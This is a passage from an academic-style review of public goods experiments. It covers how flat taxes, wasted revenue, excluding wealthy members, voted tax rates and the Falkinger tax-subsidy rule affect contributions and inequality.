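and average income stays the same, so a 50 percent tax halves both the gap and the Gini coefficient for any given set of contributions. If players with endowments of 30, 30, 10 and 10 all keep everything, the tax leaves them with 25, 25, 15 and 15, and the Gini falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The group is no richer for it. A moderate tax on selfish players in the linear game therefore buys equality without cooperation.

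### Taxes below the threshold

A tax that is too low to move selfish players may still move others. Consider a player who dislikes inequality and is ahead of everyone else in her group. In Fehr and Schmidt's model she contributes without a tax if γ_i, the weight she puts on being ahead, exceeds 1 − m. The tax makes contributing cheaper, but it also shrinks her lead, so a contributed unit now reduces that lead by only 1 − t. She contributes if

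γ_i > [1 − m − t(n − 1)/n] / (1 − t)

With n = 4 and m = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.6 without a tax, 0.45 at 50 percent and 0.25 at 70 percent. It falls because the tax reduces the cost of contributing faster than it weakens her reason to contribute. But even a 70 percent tax would not lead most people to contribute if this were their only motive, because Fehr and Schmidt put most people's γ_i at 0.25 or less.

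Suchon and Théroude's model, in which people want to give about the same share as others, suggests that the rich will respond more to the tax than the poor. With a tax of 50 percent, the net cost of giving half their units falls from 9 units to about 3.4 for a rich player with 30 units, and from 3 to 1.1 for a poor player with 10. The smaller difference in cost should bring the share that the rich give closer to the share that the poor give.

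### When private returns diminish

Selfish players also respond to moderate taxes if each further unit they keep is worth less than the one before. In the two-player game from the previous section, a player who has x units to spend privately gets 5x − 0.05x² from them, plus 1 for every unit in the fund. If the experimenter taxes the units each player keeps at rate t and returns the revenue in equal parts before the players spend what they have, giving one unit to the fund reduces a player's private spending by 1 − t/2 units. A selfish player gives until the value of her last private unit, multiplied by 1 − t/2, equals 1.

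| Tax rate | Price of giving | Total C, endowments 50 and 50 | Total C, endowments 35 and 65 | Earnings, endowments 35 and 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 | 25 | 138.8 and 145 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 26.7 | 27.8 | 142.3 and 143.9 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 32 | 32 | 144.2 and 144.2 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 145 and 145 |

Contributions rise with each increase in the tax rate, and a tax of 100 percent produces the total that is best for the pair. At that rate the players have equal private incomes whatever they do, so each gains most by choosing what is best for both. The poorer player benefits from the tax, while the richer one loses a little at moderate rates.

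When both players contribute, they also keep equal amounts, so each gets back exactly what she pays in tax. The tax still raises contributions, because a player who kept more would lose part of the extra money to her partner. Lump-sum transfers move money between the players but don't change how much a player gives up by contributing.

Uler (2009), in *Public goods provision and redistributive taxation*, analysed donations that people can deduct from their taxable income. A higher tax lowers the price of donating, which encourages giving (the substitution effect), but it can also leave donors with less to spend, which discourages giving (the income effect). Uler showed that the substitution effect is stronger for a general class of preferences, so donations rise with the tax rate. Under complete redistribution, people provide the efficient amount of the public good, however unequal their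 incomes were before tax.

That conclusion takes incomes as given. Uler warns that the gains from the tax may disappear if people know about the tax when they decide how much to earn and the redistribution does not take their effort into account. In the linear game, a player who earns one more unit and keeps it has 1 − t(n − 1)/n of it left, which is the same as the price of giving. At a tax rate of 80 percent in a group of four, that is 0.4 units, and she would get no more by contributing the unit. The tax rate at which giving becomes worthwhile therefore also takes away three-fifths of the reward for earning. Most public goods experiments give players their money before any tax applies, so they do not measure how the tax affects earning.

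### Uler's experiment

*Public goods provision, inequality and taxes* (Uler, 2010) tested the theory in the laboratory, varying both the tax rate and the inequality of incomes before tax. According to Cartwright and colleagues, players did not accumulate wealth and paid tax only on what they earned from the money they kept. The earnings formula was quadratic, as in the example above, so a selfish player had reason to contribute more as the price of contributing fell.

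Participants contributed more when the tax was higher and less when incomes before tax were more equal. Both results agree with the theory. The second result is the opposite of what usually happens in linear games, but it fits the example above, where endowments of 35 and 65 produce a larger fund than equal endowments when the tax is low.

These findings help to separate two effects of a flat tax: it narrows incomes and lowers the price of giving. If a more equal distribution of income lowers contributions in this game, the narrower incomes should have reduced contributions. Contributions rose anyway, which suggests that the lower price of giving had the stronger influence. This inference is not conclusive, since players may react differently to incomes that are equal from the start and incomes that a tax later makes more equal. Richer players also gave less than the theory predicts and poorer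 players gave more, as in several other experiments with diminishing returns.

### When part of the revenue is lost

So far the tax has returned everything it collected. Real governments have administrative costs and spend money on things that some taxpayers do not value. Sheremeta and Uler (2020), in *The Impact of Taxes and Wasteful Government Spending on Giving*, extended the theory to a tax on kept money that loses a share w of its revenue. A player then gets back only (1 − w)/n of each unit of tax she pays, and the price of giving becomes

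1 − t + t(1 − w)/n

Waste strengthens the incentive to contribute, because a player who keeps her money gets less of the tax back. In the linear game with n = 4 and m = 0.4, the tax rate above which contributing is profitable falls from 80 percent without waste to 69 percent if half the revenue is lost and 60 percent if all of it is lost. Above this threshold, selfish players contribute everything, so no tax is collected or wasted. Below it, they keep everything and lose the wasted part of the tax. With a 50 percent tax and all revenue lost, players who started with 20 units end with 10.

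The result now depends on what the government taxes. If it also taxes income from the fund and wastes all the revenue, contributing one unit changes a player's income by (1 − t)(m − 1). This is negative at every rate below 100 percent, so the tax never makes contributing profitable.

For donors with diminishing private returns, waste has opposing effects. It lowers the price of giving but leaves them with less to give. The balance depends on how quickly money loses its value to a person as she gets richer. Let θ be the percentage by which the value of another dollar falls when her spending rises by 1 percent. If θ is the same at all levels of spending, Sheremeta and Uler show that donations fall as waste increases when

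θ > (1 − wt) / (n × price of giving)

The effect of the tax rate is more predictable. If some of the revenue is returned, donations rise with the rate whenever θ is 1 or less.

Each unit increase in w lowers the price of giving by only t/n, so waste affects the price less in larger groups. With three people who have $30 each, a 50 percent tax and no donations, going from no waste to complete waste cuts the price from 0.67 to 0.50, but also cuts each person's income from $30 to $15. In a country of millions, the loss of income would be the same but the price would hardly change. The theory therefore predicts that waste always reduces donations in a large enough population.

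These predictions assume that the government and the charity provide different goods. If tax revenue pays for the same good as the donations, they reverse. A higher tax then replaces voluntary giving, as a compulsory contribution does, and more waste leads donors to give more because taxes provide less of the good.

### Donations to real charities

Sheremeta and Uler tested the theory with 204 students at the University of Michigan. After a 20-minute test, each student joined a group of three. In some groups everyone received $30, while in others the best performer received $45, the middle one $30 and the worst $15. Each group could donate to one charity, such as the American Red Cross or Doctors Without Borders. The experimenters then taxed the money the students kept, returned part of the revenue to the group in equal shares and took back the rest. The instructions never used the word "waste"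 for the money taken back.

Each student made ten decisions on one screen, one without a tax and nine with different combinations of tax and waste. The computer chose one at random to carry out. The table gives the average donations for the nine decisions with a tax.

| Tax rate | Share of revenue lost | Price of giving | Donation, equal incomes | Donation, unequal incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
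| 25% | None | 0.83 | $3.97 | $4.75 |
| 50% | None | 0.67 | $4.06 | $4.90 |
| 75% | None | 0.50 | $4.18 | $4.57 |
| 25% | Half | 0.79 | $3.02 | $3.58 |
| 50% | Half | 0.58 | $2.53 | $3.67 |
| 75% | Half | 0.38 | $2.85 | $3.48 |
| 25% | All | 0.75 | $2.06 | $2.83 |
| 50% | All | 0.50 | $2.04 | $2.85 |
| 75% | All | 0.25 | $2.58 | $4.25 |

The tax rate had no significant overall effect on donations. With equal incomes and no waste, tripling the rate from 25 to 75 percent cut the price of giving by 40 percent, but average donations rose by only 5 percent. With unequal incomes, donations fell slightly. Waste had a large and highly significant negative effect overall. The last row is an exception, because with unequal incomes and a 75 percent tax, donations were higher when all the revenue was lost than when half was, though the difference was not significant.

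Two rows of the table have the same price of giving, 0.50, so any difference in donations between them isn't due to price. With equal incomes, students gave $4.18 when the tax was 75 percent and fully returned, but $2.04 when it was 50 percent and not returned. If nobody had donated, students would have had $30 left in the first case and $15 in the second.

Lower income, the theory's explanation for the fall in donations, doesn't fit all the results. At a tax of 25 percent, complete waste cut a non-donor's income by a quarter and average donations by almost half. Yet students who received $45 did not give significantly more than those who received $15, which is hard to reconcile with such a strong response to income. Students may have disliked seeing the group's money wasted, or reacted to the contrast between decisions that appeared side by side. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

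Sheremeta and Uler found some support for the theory when they estimated θ from students' 15 choices between a gamble and a sure payment. People for whom extra money loses value quickly should avoid gambles. As predicted, the more cautious students reduced their donations as waste rose. The least cautious did not increase theirs, contrary to the theory, but they reacted much less to waste than the others.

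The experimenters also tested whether students needed practice to notice that a higher tax made giving cheaper. Another 90 students played 15 rounds and learned the results after each one. Only the tax rate varied, and half the revenue was always lost. Donations still did not respond to the rate.

This seems to contradict Uler's earlier experiment, but the two differ in whether givers get money back. In a public goods game, part of each contribution returns to the contributor, so a fall in the price of contributing can turn a loss into a gain. A donation to a charity pays the donor nothing, so a selfish person gives nothing at any price above zero. Roughly half of the students in the donation experiment gave nothing. Sheremeta and Uler argue that results from public goods games may not carry over to charities. For the same reason, the donation result is weak evidence against a flat tax among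 people who share in what they pay for. Neither experiment used the linear game, so neither tested whether people start to contribute at its threshold.

Studies of real tax changes are inconclusive. The estimates that Sheremeta and Uler review range from 0.2 percent to more than 1 percent for the rise in donations with each 1 percent fall in the price of giving.

### Leaving the richest member out

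A tax that exempts the rich raises little money to redistribute. Imagine six people with incomes of 20, 20, 20, 60, 60 and 560, none of whom contributes to a fund. A 10 percent tax on everyone, returned in equal shares, raises the lowest incomes from 20 to about 30. If the richest person neither pays the tax nor shares in the revenue, the lowest incomes rise only to 21.6.

Angelovski, Galliera and Güth (2017), in *Excluding the Wealthy From Compulsory Solidarity*, studied such an exclusion with these six endowments, but in a public goods game without a tax. They had in mind systems such as German health insurance, which people above an income threshold may leave. In one version of the game, only the five poorer players could contribute to the fund and benefit from it. In the other, the wealthy player also took part. Despite the word "compulsory" in the title, contributions were voluntary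 in both versions, and nobody could contribute more than 20 units. After each round, the wealthy player could pay to learn what individual players had contributed, and could give them money directly.

The 288 students played two sequences of 12 rounds with m = 0.4. When the wealthy player took part, the others contributed more.

| Player's endowment | Average contribution, wealthy player excluded | Average contribution, wealthy player included |
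|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.25 | 6.19 |
| 60 | 4.95 | 6.81 |
| 560 | — | 7.96 |

The wealthy contributed the most units but only 1.4 percent of what they had, compared with 31 percent for the poorest players. Still, every class earned more on average when the wealthy took part, and the Gini coefficient was lower in every round.

The average contributions imply that, before gifts and spending on information, the wealthy player gained about 8 units a round from being included and each of the others about 5. The absolute gap between the wealthy player and the others therefore grew slightly, but the Gini fell because 5 units are a much larger share of a small income. A common fund that pays everyone the same amount can lower relative inequality even when the richest member gains the most from it.

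Angelovski and colleagues suggest that the others cooperated more because a rule that applied to everyone seemed fairer. But they acknowledge a confound: including a sixth player with m unchanged also raised the group's total return on each contributed unit from 2.0 to 2.4. They recalculated earnings without the wealthy player's contributions and found that the others still earned more. This does not remove the confound, because the higher return may have led the others to contribute more. The others may also have been cooperating conditionally, in response to the wealthy player's contributions.

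Wealthy players gave away about the same amount in both versions, averaging 9.5 units a round when included in the system and 9.8 when excluded. They gave more often when included, in 58 percent of rounds compared with 40 percent, and those who made gifts contributed more to the fund than those who did not. Contributing did not replace private giving in this game, contrary to the common objection that the wealthy will give less to charity if they are included in such systems. However, with a limit of 20 units out of 560, they could easily afford both.

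### Does a tax replace punishment?

Groups without a tax can deal with free riders by punishing them. In many experiments, players can pay to reduce the earnings of others, and they mostly do this to people who contributed little. Punishment can sustain cooperation, but it destroys money. If players punish because they dislike free riders earning more than contributors, a tax that narrows that gap should make them punish less.

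Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, tested this with 320 participants in Nice, who played a single round in groups of four. In half of the groups, each player started with 240 units. In the other half, the four players started with 43, 146, 251 and 520 units, a Gini coefficient of 0.4. Within each half, some groups faced a flat tax with equal returns and others did not. Each player then received 60 more units, which they could spend on punishment. Each unit spent took 3 units from the person punished, so the group lost 4 units in total.

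Participants learned about the tax only after they had contributed, so the experiment cannot show whether a tax raises contributions. They learned about punishment after that, and there were no later rounds, which rules out punishing to improve later behaviour.

The tax did not significantly change the total amount of punishment, whether endowments were equal or not. Players whose questionnaire answers showed a stronger dislike of inequality also did not punish free riders more. Andersson and colleagues preregistered both hypotheses, and the experiment was large enough to detect small-to-medium effects. The questionnaire may be a poor measure of why people punish, but the comparison between taxed and untaxed groups does not depend on it.

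An unplanned analysis did find a change in who received the punishment. In unequal groups without a tax, a free rider with 100 more units of earnings received about 3.1 more units of punishment. With the tax, the figure was 0.7, which is indistinguishable from zero, so players punished rich and poor free riders about equally. The difference between the two figures remained after allowing for how much the punished player had contributed. Players without the tax therefore seem to have used some of their punishment to reduce the earnings of richer players.

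The result is exploratory and comes from 543 individual decisions, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, a flat tax serves one purpose of punishment, reducing the incomes of the rich, but people remain just as willing to pay to punish those who did not contribute. Andersson and colleagues think the remaining punishment is mostly retaliation for unfair treatment, which a tax does not undo.

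## Taxes when each round's earnings become the next round's endowment

In the repeated games described so far, players start every round with fresh money, so a bad round does not limit what they can give in the next one. Many real groups have only what they earned before. A partnership, for example, pays for new projects out of past profits. In a dynamic public goods game, each player's earnings from one round become their endowment for the next. A tax can then change how fast the group's wealth grows, and its effects build up over the rounds.

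### How contributions compound

Gächter, Mengel and colleagues (2017) studied such a game in *Growth and inequality in public good provision*. Players receive money once, before the first round, and the experimenters pay them what they hold after the last. If player i starts round k with e_i(k) and contributes c_i(k), the next endowment is

e_i(k+1) = e_i(k) − c_i(k) + mC(k)

Groups have four members, and the experimenters multiply the fund by 1.5, so m = 0.375. Each contributed unit costs its giver 0.625 but adds half a unit to the group's money. If a group contributes 40 percent of its money in a round, its total therefore grows by 20 percent.

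| Share of the group's money contributed in every round | Growth per round | Average held after 15 rounds, starting from 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30 |
| 20% | 10% | 125 |
| 40% | 20% | 462 |
| 60% | 30% | 1,536 |
| 80% | 40% | 4,667 |
| 100% | 50% | 13,137 |

Doubling the share from 40 to 80 percent makes the group ten times richer by the end.

Any initial inequality would disappear if all players contributed their full endowments in the first round, but if one player gives less than another in every round, the gap between their endowments grows each time.

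In the treatment without punishment, 152 people in Maastricht started with 20 units each and played 10 or 15 rounds. They contributed about 55 percent of their money at first and 35 percent by the eighth round. In the longer games the share fell to between 10 and 20 percent, much as in ordinary public goods games. But the number of units contributed rose for most of the game because players had more to give. Inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose from zero to about 0.2.

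Every group started with 80 units in total. After 15 rounds, the poorest group held 155 and the richest held 8,687. The mean was 1,503 and the median was 422.

Letting players punish each other did not make groups richer. Punishment destroyed money that could have grown, and free riders, who tended to be the richest members, could afford to punish the most.

Growth can also fail almost completely. In *Dynamic Public Goods*, an earlier experiment with a single initial endowment, players contributed very little, mostly because the cooperative ones ran out of money. Under the formula above, a player who contributes everything while the others give nothing has 37.5 percent of her money left after one round and 14 percent after two.

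### What a tax changes

A flat tax returned in equal shares gives a contributor back some of the money she loses by contributing. Suppose four players start with 30 units each, and three always contribute everything while the fourth never contributes.

| | Free rider holds | Each contributor holds | Group holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 rounds, no tax | 102 | 38 | 216 |
| After 2 rounds, 50% tax | 75 | 49 | 221 |
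| After 15 rounds, no tax | about 1,340 | about 180 | about 1,870 |
| After 15 rounds, 50% tax | about 3,030 | about 1,890 | about 8,700 |

In this example, the tax makes the group more than four times richer even though nobody changes the share they give, because it moves money from a player who would keep it to players who put it into the fund. Even the free rider ends up better off. A tax can therefore raise wealth in an experiment without raising the average share contributed.

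The tax applies every round, so it also stops old gaps between players from accumulating. At a tax rate of 50 percent, only an eighth of a gap remains after three rounds.

The incentive to contribute changes for the same reason. Within a single round, contributing pays only if the tax is above 83 percent, by the threshold formula for a flat tax. But a player who keeps a unit in round 13 of 15 pays tax on it three times before the experiment ends. If q taxes are still to come and nobody contributes in later rounds, contributing one unit changes a player's final earnings by

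(m − 1/n) − (1 − 1/n)(1 − t)^q

| Round | Taxes still to come | Combined tax rate | Effect of contributing one unit at a 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 50% | −0.25 |
| 14 | 2 | 75% | −0.06 |
| 13 | 3 | 87.5% | +0.03 |

Under a fixed 50 percent tax, selfish players who think ahead will contribute everything in round 13, which leaves them all with the same amount. In earlier rounds they know this, so each expects a quarter of any growth and has reason to contribute then too. They should therefore contribute everything for the first 13 rounds and nothing in the last two, whereas without a tax they should never contribute.

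Gächter and colleagues ran a version in which they divided all the group's money equally after every round, in effect a 100 percent tax. Contributions were 26 units higher on average than in the ordinary game. Because full equalisation makes contributing profitable, the researchers tried to weaken this incentive by paying players for one randomly chosen round instead of the last. Selfish players still had a reason to contribute in the first five of the ten rounds. The higher contributions could therefore be due to equality, the remaining incentive or the new payment rule.

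### Four tax regimes

Cartwright and colleagues tested lower taxes with 648 participants at Wuhan University, in 162 groups of four that stayed together for 15 rounds. The return from the fund was the same as in Maastricht. In some groups everyone started with 30 units, and in others two players started with 20 and two with 40. The groups faced one of four tax regimes:

- No tax, and no mention of one in the instructions.
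- A fixed tax of 50 percent in every round.
- A voted tax. Before rounds 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, each player chose a rate of 0, 10, 25 or 50 percent. The computer picked one player's choice at random and applied it for three rounds. Everyone saw how many votes each rate had received.
- A random tax. The computer drew a rate every three rounds, with probabilities that matched the votes cast at that point in the voted regime.

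Groups contributed an average of 42 percent of their endowments without a tax, 44 percent with the fixed tax, 33 percent with voted rates and 35 percent with random rates. The average Gini coefficients, in the same order, were 0.13, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.08. In the table, wealth is what players held at the end of a round, averaged over all 15 rounds.

| Tax | Starting endowments | Share contributed | Gini | Mean wealth | Median wealth |
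|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | 45% | 0.11 | 545.0 | 160.7 |
| None | Unequal | 40% | 0.14 | 411.5 | 115.4 |
| Fixed 50% | Equal | 36% | 0.03 | 364.7 | 136.4 |
| Fixed 50% | Unequal | 51% | 0.05 | 703.8 | 307.3 |
| Voted | Equal | 30% | 0.07 | 225.9 | 86.8 |
| Voted | Unequal | 35% | 0.09 | 263.5 | 98.4 |
| Random | Equal | 34% | 0.07 | 319.2 | 100.3 |
| Random | Unequal | 35% | 0.08 | 288.1 | 121.2 |

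All the taxes reduced inequality, and the fixed tax reduced it most. Without a tax, the Gini coefficient in groups that had started equal rose to about 0.20 by the last round. With each tax, inequality rose at first and then fell over time.

The effect on wealth is harder to judge because compounding raises the means far above the medians. If one group gives 20 percent in every round and another gives 60 percent, their members end with 831 units on average, compared with 462 if both groups give 40 percent. A few very cooperative groups can therefore dominate a mean. A group that started equal and contributed everything throughout would average about 2,600 units over the 15 rounds, which alone would add about 146 units to the mean of 18 groups. The difference between the means of 545.0 and 364.7 in the groups that started equal is not much larger than that and is not statistically significant.

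In groups that started unequal, the fixed tax was associated with 71 percent higher mean wealth. Here the median was higher too, so a single exceptional group cannot explain the result. Cartwright and colleagues report a highly significant difference (p < 0.001), but their test treats the four members of each group as independent. Members share a fund, so their wealth rises and falls together, and the test should compare 18 groups with 24. Accounting for this could as much as double the standard error, which would make the result borderline. When Cartwright and colleagues pooled equal and unequal starts and compared whole groups, they found no significant difference in wealth between the fixed tax and no tax (p = 0.68).

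It is also unclear why the tax should work better after an unequal start. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that people contribute more when inequality is lower. But with the fixed tax, the groups that started equal had the lowest inequality of all and contributed only 36 percent, while those that started unequal contributed 51 percent. In the unequal groups, both the poor players (58 percent) and the rich players (48 percent) contributed more than players who started equal. The difference between the two kinds of group is only marginally significant (p = 0.099), so it may be partly due to chance.

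The fixed tax did prevent one bad outcome, in which a group ends with below-median wealth and above-median inequality. This happened in 17 of 42 groups without a tax and in none of the 36 with the fixed tax. The difference is partly because the tax halves every gap between members in each round, but it still matters to members of a group whose wealth fails to grow. With voted or random rates, the most common outcome was low wealth with low inequality.

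### How players voted

Players in the voted regime came to favour high taxes. In the first vote, 10 percent was the most popular rate, with 38 percent of the votes, and 17 percent of players chose the 50 percent rate. By the last vote, 55 percent chose the 50 percent rate, while 23 percent wanted no tax. Support for the 50 percent rate also grew in the random regime, which had no real votes, and 49 percent of players there said at the end that they would prefer it.

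Players who had started rich voted for rates about 14 points lower than those who had started poor. To measure views about fairness, Cartwright and colleagues asked participants whether they would even out the pay of two interns when the difference was due to effort, and when it was due to luck. About 69 percent would do so for luck but not for effort, and 28 percent would do so in neither case. The first group voted for higher taxes and contributed about 10 percentage points more. The survey came after the game, so the game may have influenced the answers.

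Letting one randomly chosen voter decide the tax rate gives each player a reason to vote honestly, because any vote could be the one that decides. This method made little difference to the average rate. In votes with a clear winner, the rate averaged 27.7 percent, and it would have averaged 28.0 percent if the most popular rate had applied.

### Does a higher rate raise contributions?

When players voted on the tax rate, groups contributed much more at 50 percent than at lower rates. One explanation is sorting: cooperative people vote for high taxes and would have contributed more anyway. Players who voted for 50 percent gave 46 percent of their money, compared with 29 percent for those who voted for no tax and 22 to 23 percent for those who voted for 10 or 25 percent. Assigning rates at random removes sorting because players do not choose their rate.

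| Tax rate | Contributed when voted in, all rounds | Contributed when random, all rounds | Contributed when voted in, rounds 1–3 | Contributed when random, rounds 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 34% | 46% | 44% |
| 10% | 25% | 37% | 36% | 44% |
| 25% | 21% | 33% | 36% | 48% |
| 50% | 45% | 38% | 68% | 64% |

Over all rounds, the difference between a 50 percent tax and no tax is 15 points when players voted on the rate and only 4 when the computer drew it. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that sorting explains most of the pattern under voting.

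The averages over all rounds probably understate the effect of the rate itself, though. The random rates followed the votes, so the 50 percent rate came up more often late in the game, when contributions were falling under every regime. In the first three rounds, groups with a random 50 percent tax contributed 64 percent, 20 points more than groups with a random rate of zero. That comparison avoids the timing problem but is imprecise, because with a 17 percent chance of drawing the highest rate, only about seven of the 42 groups would have faced it.

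Votes may also have worked as signals, since a player who sees that the others want low taxes may conclude that they do not intend to cooperate, and give less. In the voted regime, players contributed roughly 7 to 10 points more when the other three members' votes averaged 10 points higher, after controlling for the tax rate that applied. The early rounds also fit this idea, because rates of 10 and 25 percent went with lower contributions when players had voted for them than when the computer had drawn them.

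But votes and contributions may also be linked through the group's history. After the first three rounds, members of a group that has cooperated well may vote for higher taxes and contribute more, even if they learn nothing from the votes. Only the first vote is unaffected by this history.

Neither sorting nor signals can explain why contributions were almost as low with random rates as with voted ones. Even in the first three rounds, players who drew a rate of zero gave 44 percent, while those who had not been told about any tax gave 56 percent. Both groups faced the same rate, so something else about the random regime must have discouraged giving. Players may have reacted to the uncertainty about later rates or to the idea of a tax. The experiment does not separate the two, but its results for a fixed tax do not carry over to a rate that keeps changing.

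### Two theoretical benchmarks

Cartwright and colleagues compared their results with two predictions. The first assumes that all players are selfish and know that the others are too. Nobody then contributes under any tax, the group's wealth does not grow, and a tax only reduces the initial inequality. Rich players vote for no tax, and poor players vote for a 50 percent tax.

In the second, players think the others may contribute everything at first and then match the smallest share anyone gave in the previous round. Even selfish players therefore contribute everything until near the end, to keep the others cooperating. The first round removes any initial inequality. According to Cartwright and colleagues, a higher tax shortens this period of cooperation, so everyone votes for no tax.

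Players followed neither benchmark. Contributions started high and declined, groups grew wealthier, and gaps appeared even between players who had started equal. The second benchmark fits the growth better, but it assumes that everyone behaves alike, so it cannot produce those gaps or show a tax reducing them. Neither benchmark predicts that most players would come to vote for 50 percent.

Part of the mismatch comes from the theory. The proof of the first prediction compares what a player holds just after one round's tax and leaves out later taxes. With later taxes included, as in the calculation for rounds 13 to 15 above, selfish players should contribute for most of the game under a fixed 50 percent tax. They should also choose 50 percent in the last vote, because that rate would lead everyone to contribute in round 13 and give each player 1.5 times the group's average. The exception is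 players who already hold more than that.

The second prediction has a different problem. In Cartwright and colleagues' formula, a higher tax reduces the number of further cooperative rounds a player must expect for contributing to be worthwhile. They interpret this number as the length of cooperation. But players who need fewer remaining rounds to justify contributing can keep contributing until closer to the end. The tax should therefore lengthen cooperation, which also fits the reasoning that it makes free riding less profitable.

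The corrected theory makes the votes for high taxes easier to explain, but the contributions harder to explain. It predicts that in the first 13 rounds, selfish players would contribute everything with the fixed tax and nothing without it. But players contributed almost the same share with the tax as without it, and the share declined at a similar pace. Few of them seem to have realized that the taxes would compound. The larger differences in the early rounds of the random regime suggest that a high rate can affect contributions, but they come from too few groups to be conclusive.

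### When incomes change by chance

In the dynamic game, a player's future income depends on what the group contributes today. In *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics*, Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado (2025) instead present a theoretical model in which the group's set of incomes stays the same, but members sometimes swap incomes by chance. In every round, each member decides what share of their income to put into a common fund, which the group divides equally without multiplying it. Sharing is still valuable because an extra unit of income matters more to someone who is poor, so the fund works as insurance against becoming poor.

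A contribution norm sets the share of income that members give at each income level. Everyone follows it until someone violates it, and then it ends for good. The richest member is most tempted to break it. If members never swap income ranks, the richest has nothing to gain from insurance and the norm cannot last. The more often they swap, the less patient they need to be to sustain the norm.

Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado then add a government that taxes everyone's income at the same rate and returns most of the revenue in equal shares. The tax can support the norm by reducing what a rich member gains from breaking it. It can also crowd out private sharing by making it less bad to be poor without the norm.

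A two-person example shows how these effects compare. In every round, one person has 30 units and the other has 10, and each is equally likely to be the richer one. The norm is to pool everything, which gives each person 20. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income and the government returns all its revenue.

| | No tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Each has, if both follow the norm | 20 | 20 |
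| The rich person has, in the round when they break it | 35 | 27.5 |
| They have after the norm ends | 30 or 10 | 25 or 15 |
| Weight each must put on the next round, relative to this one, for the norm to last | 80% | 91% |

The tax reduces the temptation to break the norm, but it reduces the need for insurance even more. People whose patience lies between the two thresholds would share voluntarily without the tax but stop sharing with it.

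In the full model, the best tax rate depends on whether private sharing can survive. If it cannot, the best rate rises with inequality. If it can, the best rate is the one at which the sharing norm is only just sustainable. That rate is lower when inequality is greater, when people change places more often, and when the norm requires the rich to give more. A government that ignored private sharing could therefore set the tax too high.

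No experiment has yet tested these results, and they apply to funds that only redistribute. In such funds, a tax can redistribute as much as voluntary contributions do, apart from the revenue it loses. In the dynamic public goods game, contributions also add to the money the group has in later rounds. A tax can move that money to people who will contribute it, but if nobody contributes, the group has no more to share than it had at the start.

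## Charging below-average contributors and paying above-average ones

A flat tax makes contributing cheaper by taking part of what players keep. A group can also base each player's tax or subsidy on how much they contribute. Falkinger (1996), in *Efficient private provision of public goods by rewarding deviations from average*, proposed that a government reward people who give more to a public good than others do on average and penalise those who give less. Economists call this tax-subsidy rule the Falkinger mechanism.

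If a_i is the average contribution of the other n − 1 players, player i receives

β(c_i − a_i)

and pays when this amount is negative. With β = 0.5 and an average of 10 among the others, a player who gives 16 units receives 3, and a player who gives 4 pays 3.

The charges always cover the rewards. Because a_i = (C − c_i)/(n − 1), the payments to all the players add up to

β[C − Σ(C − c_i)/(n − 1)] = β[C − (nC − C)/(n − 1)] = 0

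Total charges equal total payments whatever the players contribute, so the rule has a balanced budget. A player who contributes one more unit gains β, and each of the others loses β/(n − 1).

### The rate that makes contributing pay

In the linear game, player i now earns

π_i = e_i − c_i + mC + β(c_i − a_i)

Her own contribution does not affect a_i, so one more unit changes her earnings by m + β − 1. Contributing pays when

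β > 1 − m

and selfish players then contribute everything, whatever the others do. With m = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6. Suppose four players have 20 units each and β is 0.7. A player who keeps everything while the others give everything pays 14 units, so she ends with 30 instead of 44. She would have earned 32 by contributing.

The rule also means that the first player to contribute doesn't lose money. If nobody contributes, nobody pays or receives anything. A player who then gives 10 units loses 6 on the contribution but receives 7 from the others, for a net gain of 1. In Ramalingam and Stoddard's equalised groups, the first player to contribute lost money.

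When endowments are equal, the Falkinger mechanism and a flat tax are the same rule. A tax at rate t has the same effect as a charge at β = t(n − 1)/n, so in a group of four the 80 percent tax that makes contributing worthwhile corresponds to β = 0.6. When endowments differ, the tax does something more. If ē is the average endowment, a player's net receipt from the tax is

t(ē − e_i) + t[(n − 1)/n](c_i − a_i)

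The first term is a lump-sum transfer from rich to poor, and the second is the Falkinger mechanism. Unlike the tax, the mechanism leaves out this transfer. It therefore does not reduce the reward for earning, but it also has nothing that narrows the gap between rich and poor.

### Reaching the efficient level without knowing preferences

When private returns diminish, the group does best if players contribute some of their money and keep the rest. A government would have to know how much everyone values the fund and their own money to order each person to give the right amount, but it can apply Falkinger's rule knowing only the number of players.

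Let v_i be the amount of private money that player i would give up for one more unit in the fund. If a contributed unit adds one unit to the fund, the efficient level is the one at which these amounts add up to 1 across the group. At that point, another unit is worth exactly what it costs. Without a rule, each contributor stops at v_i = 1, because she bears the full cost of a unit and ignores its value to the others. Under the rule, a contributed unit costs her only 1 − β, so she continues until v_i = 1 − β. If everyone contributes something, the amounts add up to n(1 − β), which equals 1 when

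β = (n − 1)/n

The rate is 1/2 for a pair and 3/4 for a group of four. It does not depend on the players' preferences, because each player reveals her own v_i by deciding when to stop.

The table applies the rule to the two-player game with diminishing private returns, in which each player has 50 units.

| β | Each player keeps | Total C | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 140 |
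| 1/3 | 35 | 30 | 143.75 |
| 9/19 | 31 | 38 | 144.95 |
| Just below 1/2 | About 30 | About 40 | About 145 |

The rate should be slightly below (n − 1)/n, because at exactly that rate each player has e_i − C/n left to spend, no matter who contributed. In the example, any two contributions that add up to 40 then form an equilibrium, and players cannot know which one to expect.

Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004), in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, argue that the rule loses its informational advantage in a linear game, where β has to exceed a threshold that depends on preferences. That seems too pessimistic. A government needs to know m to find the lowest rate that works, but if everyone has the same m, it can set β at (n − 1)/n knowing only the number of players. This rate is above the threshold of 1 − m whenever m is above 1/n, which is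 the condition for contributions to benefit the group at all. The charges will, however, be higher than necessary.

### Early tests of the rule

Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues (2000), in *A simple mechanism for the efficient provision of public goods*, compared groups with and without the mechanism in a large series of experiments. They varied group size and the payoff functions, using both linear games and games with diminishing private returns. They report that the mechanism brought immediate, large gains in efficiency in many settings, and that the Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour rather well.

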